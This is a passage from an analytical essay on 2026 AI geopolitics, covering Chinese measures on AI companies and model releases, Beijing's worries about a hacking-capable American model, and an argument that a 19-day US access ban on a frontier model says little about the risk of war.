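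Several measures appeared together in the coverage, but the government had adopted only some of them:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Ordering Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China | Ordered in April 2026 |
| Closer scrutiny of foreign deals involving Chinese technology and data | Adopted in May 2026 |
| Limits on foreign access to the best models | Discussed by July; no sign of a rule by December |
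| Making theft or leaks of AI technology a national security offence | Discussed by July; no sign of a rule by December |
| Limits on who can invest in AI startups | Discussed by July; no sign of a rule by December |

The measures in the first two rows stop foreigners from buying Chinese AI companies and technology, but they don't stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model.

The companies kept publishing their models, which is the strongest evidence that no general ban took effect. Z.ai took part in the ministry's talks and still released the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by the autumn. However, the government could have asked a company to keep a particular model private, and outsiders might not hear about it. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese company to build a model as good at hacking as Mythos within months. China's government would then have to decide whether to let anyone in the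 world download it, including Chinese criminals and the American military.

Chinese officials had a defensive reason to consider restrictions. According to Mint, they worried that Mythos could find flaws in software that China uses, and that someone might exploit them against Chinese interests. Anthropic describes Glasswing as a programme for defence, but Beijing can't be sure of that. The talks also started at about the time of the American order, though that might be a coincidence, since Beijing had been tightening control over its AI companies for months.

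If China did close its best models, it would hurt countries that use them to avoid depending on American AI, which Washington might withdraw. These countries could keep their old Chinese models, but to stay near the frontier they would have to choose a supplier or build their own. Rival blocs would then be more likely than they were in 2026, when anyone with enough chips could use China's best public models without joining a bloc.

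### Why this tells us little about war

Nobody came close to fighting over the Fable 5 order, but it was never likely to cause a war, because it mostly took access away from US allies. Anthropic already refused to serve China, so Chinese users lost little official access. Canada and France have no reason to think the United States will use a better chatbot to conquer them, and they couldn't realistically attack the United States if they did.

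The general ban was also short, with Fable 5 off for 19 days. In the earlier example with three states, the outsider attacked over a five-point drop in its chance of winning a war only when the drop would last for 19 years. If the prize is worth 1 a year, a state that loses five points for 19 days loses 0.05 × 19/365, or about 0.003. Fighting a war loses it 0.2, about 77 times as much. Even that comparison exaggerates the effect of the order, because foreign users still had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are nearly as good for most purposes.

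Companies and governments were also using these models mainly to write software and fix flaws, and no army is known to have depended on them in battle. If Taiwan's air defences had run on Mythos 5 during a Chinese blockade, a sudden order from Washington could have left the island exposed for those 19 days, and Beijing might have seen an opportunity.

The peaceful outcome is therefore weak evidence that selective sharing is safe. The allies' anger is also not a reliable early sign of conflict. Britain was furious when the United States ended nuclear cooperation in 1946, but both countries helped found NATO three years later.
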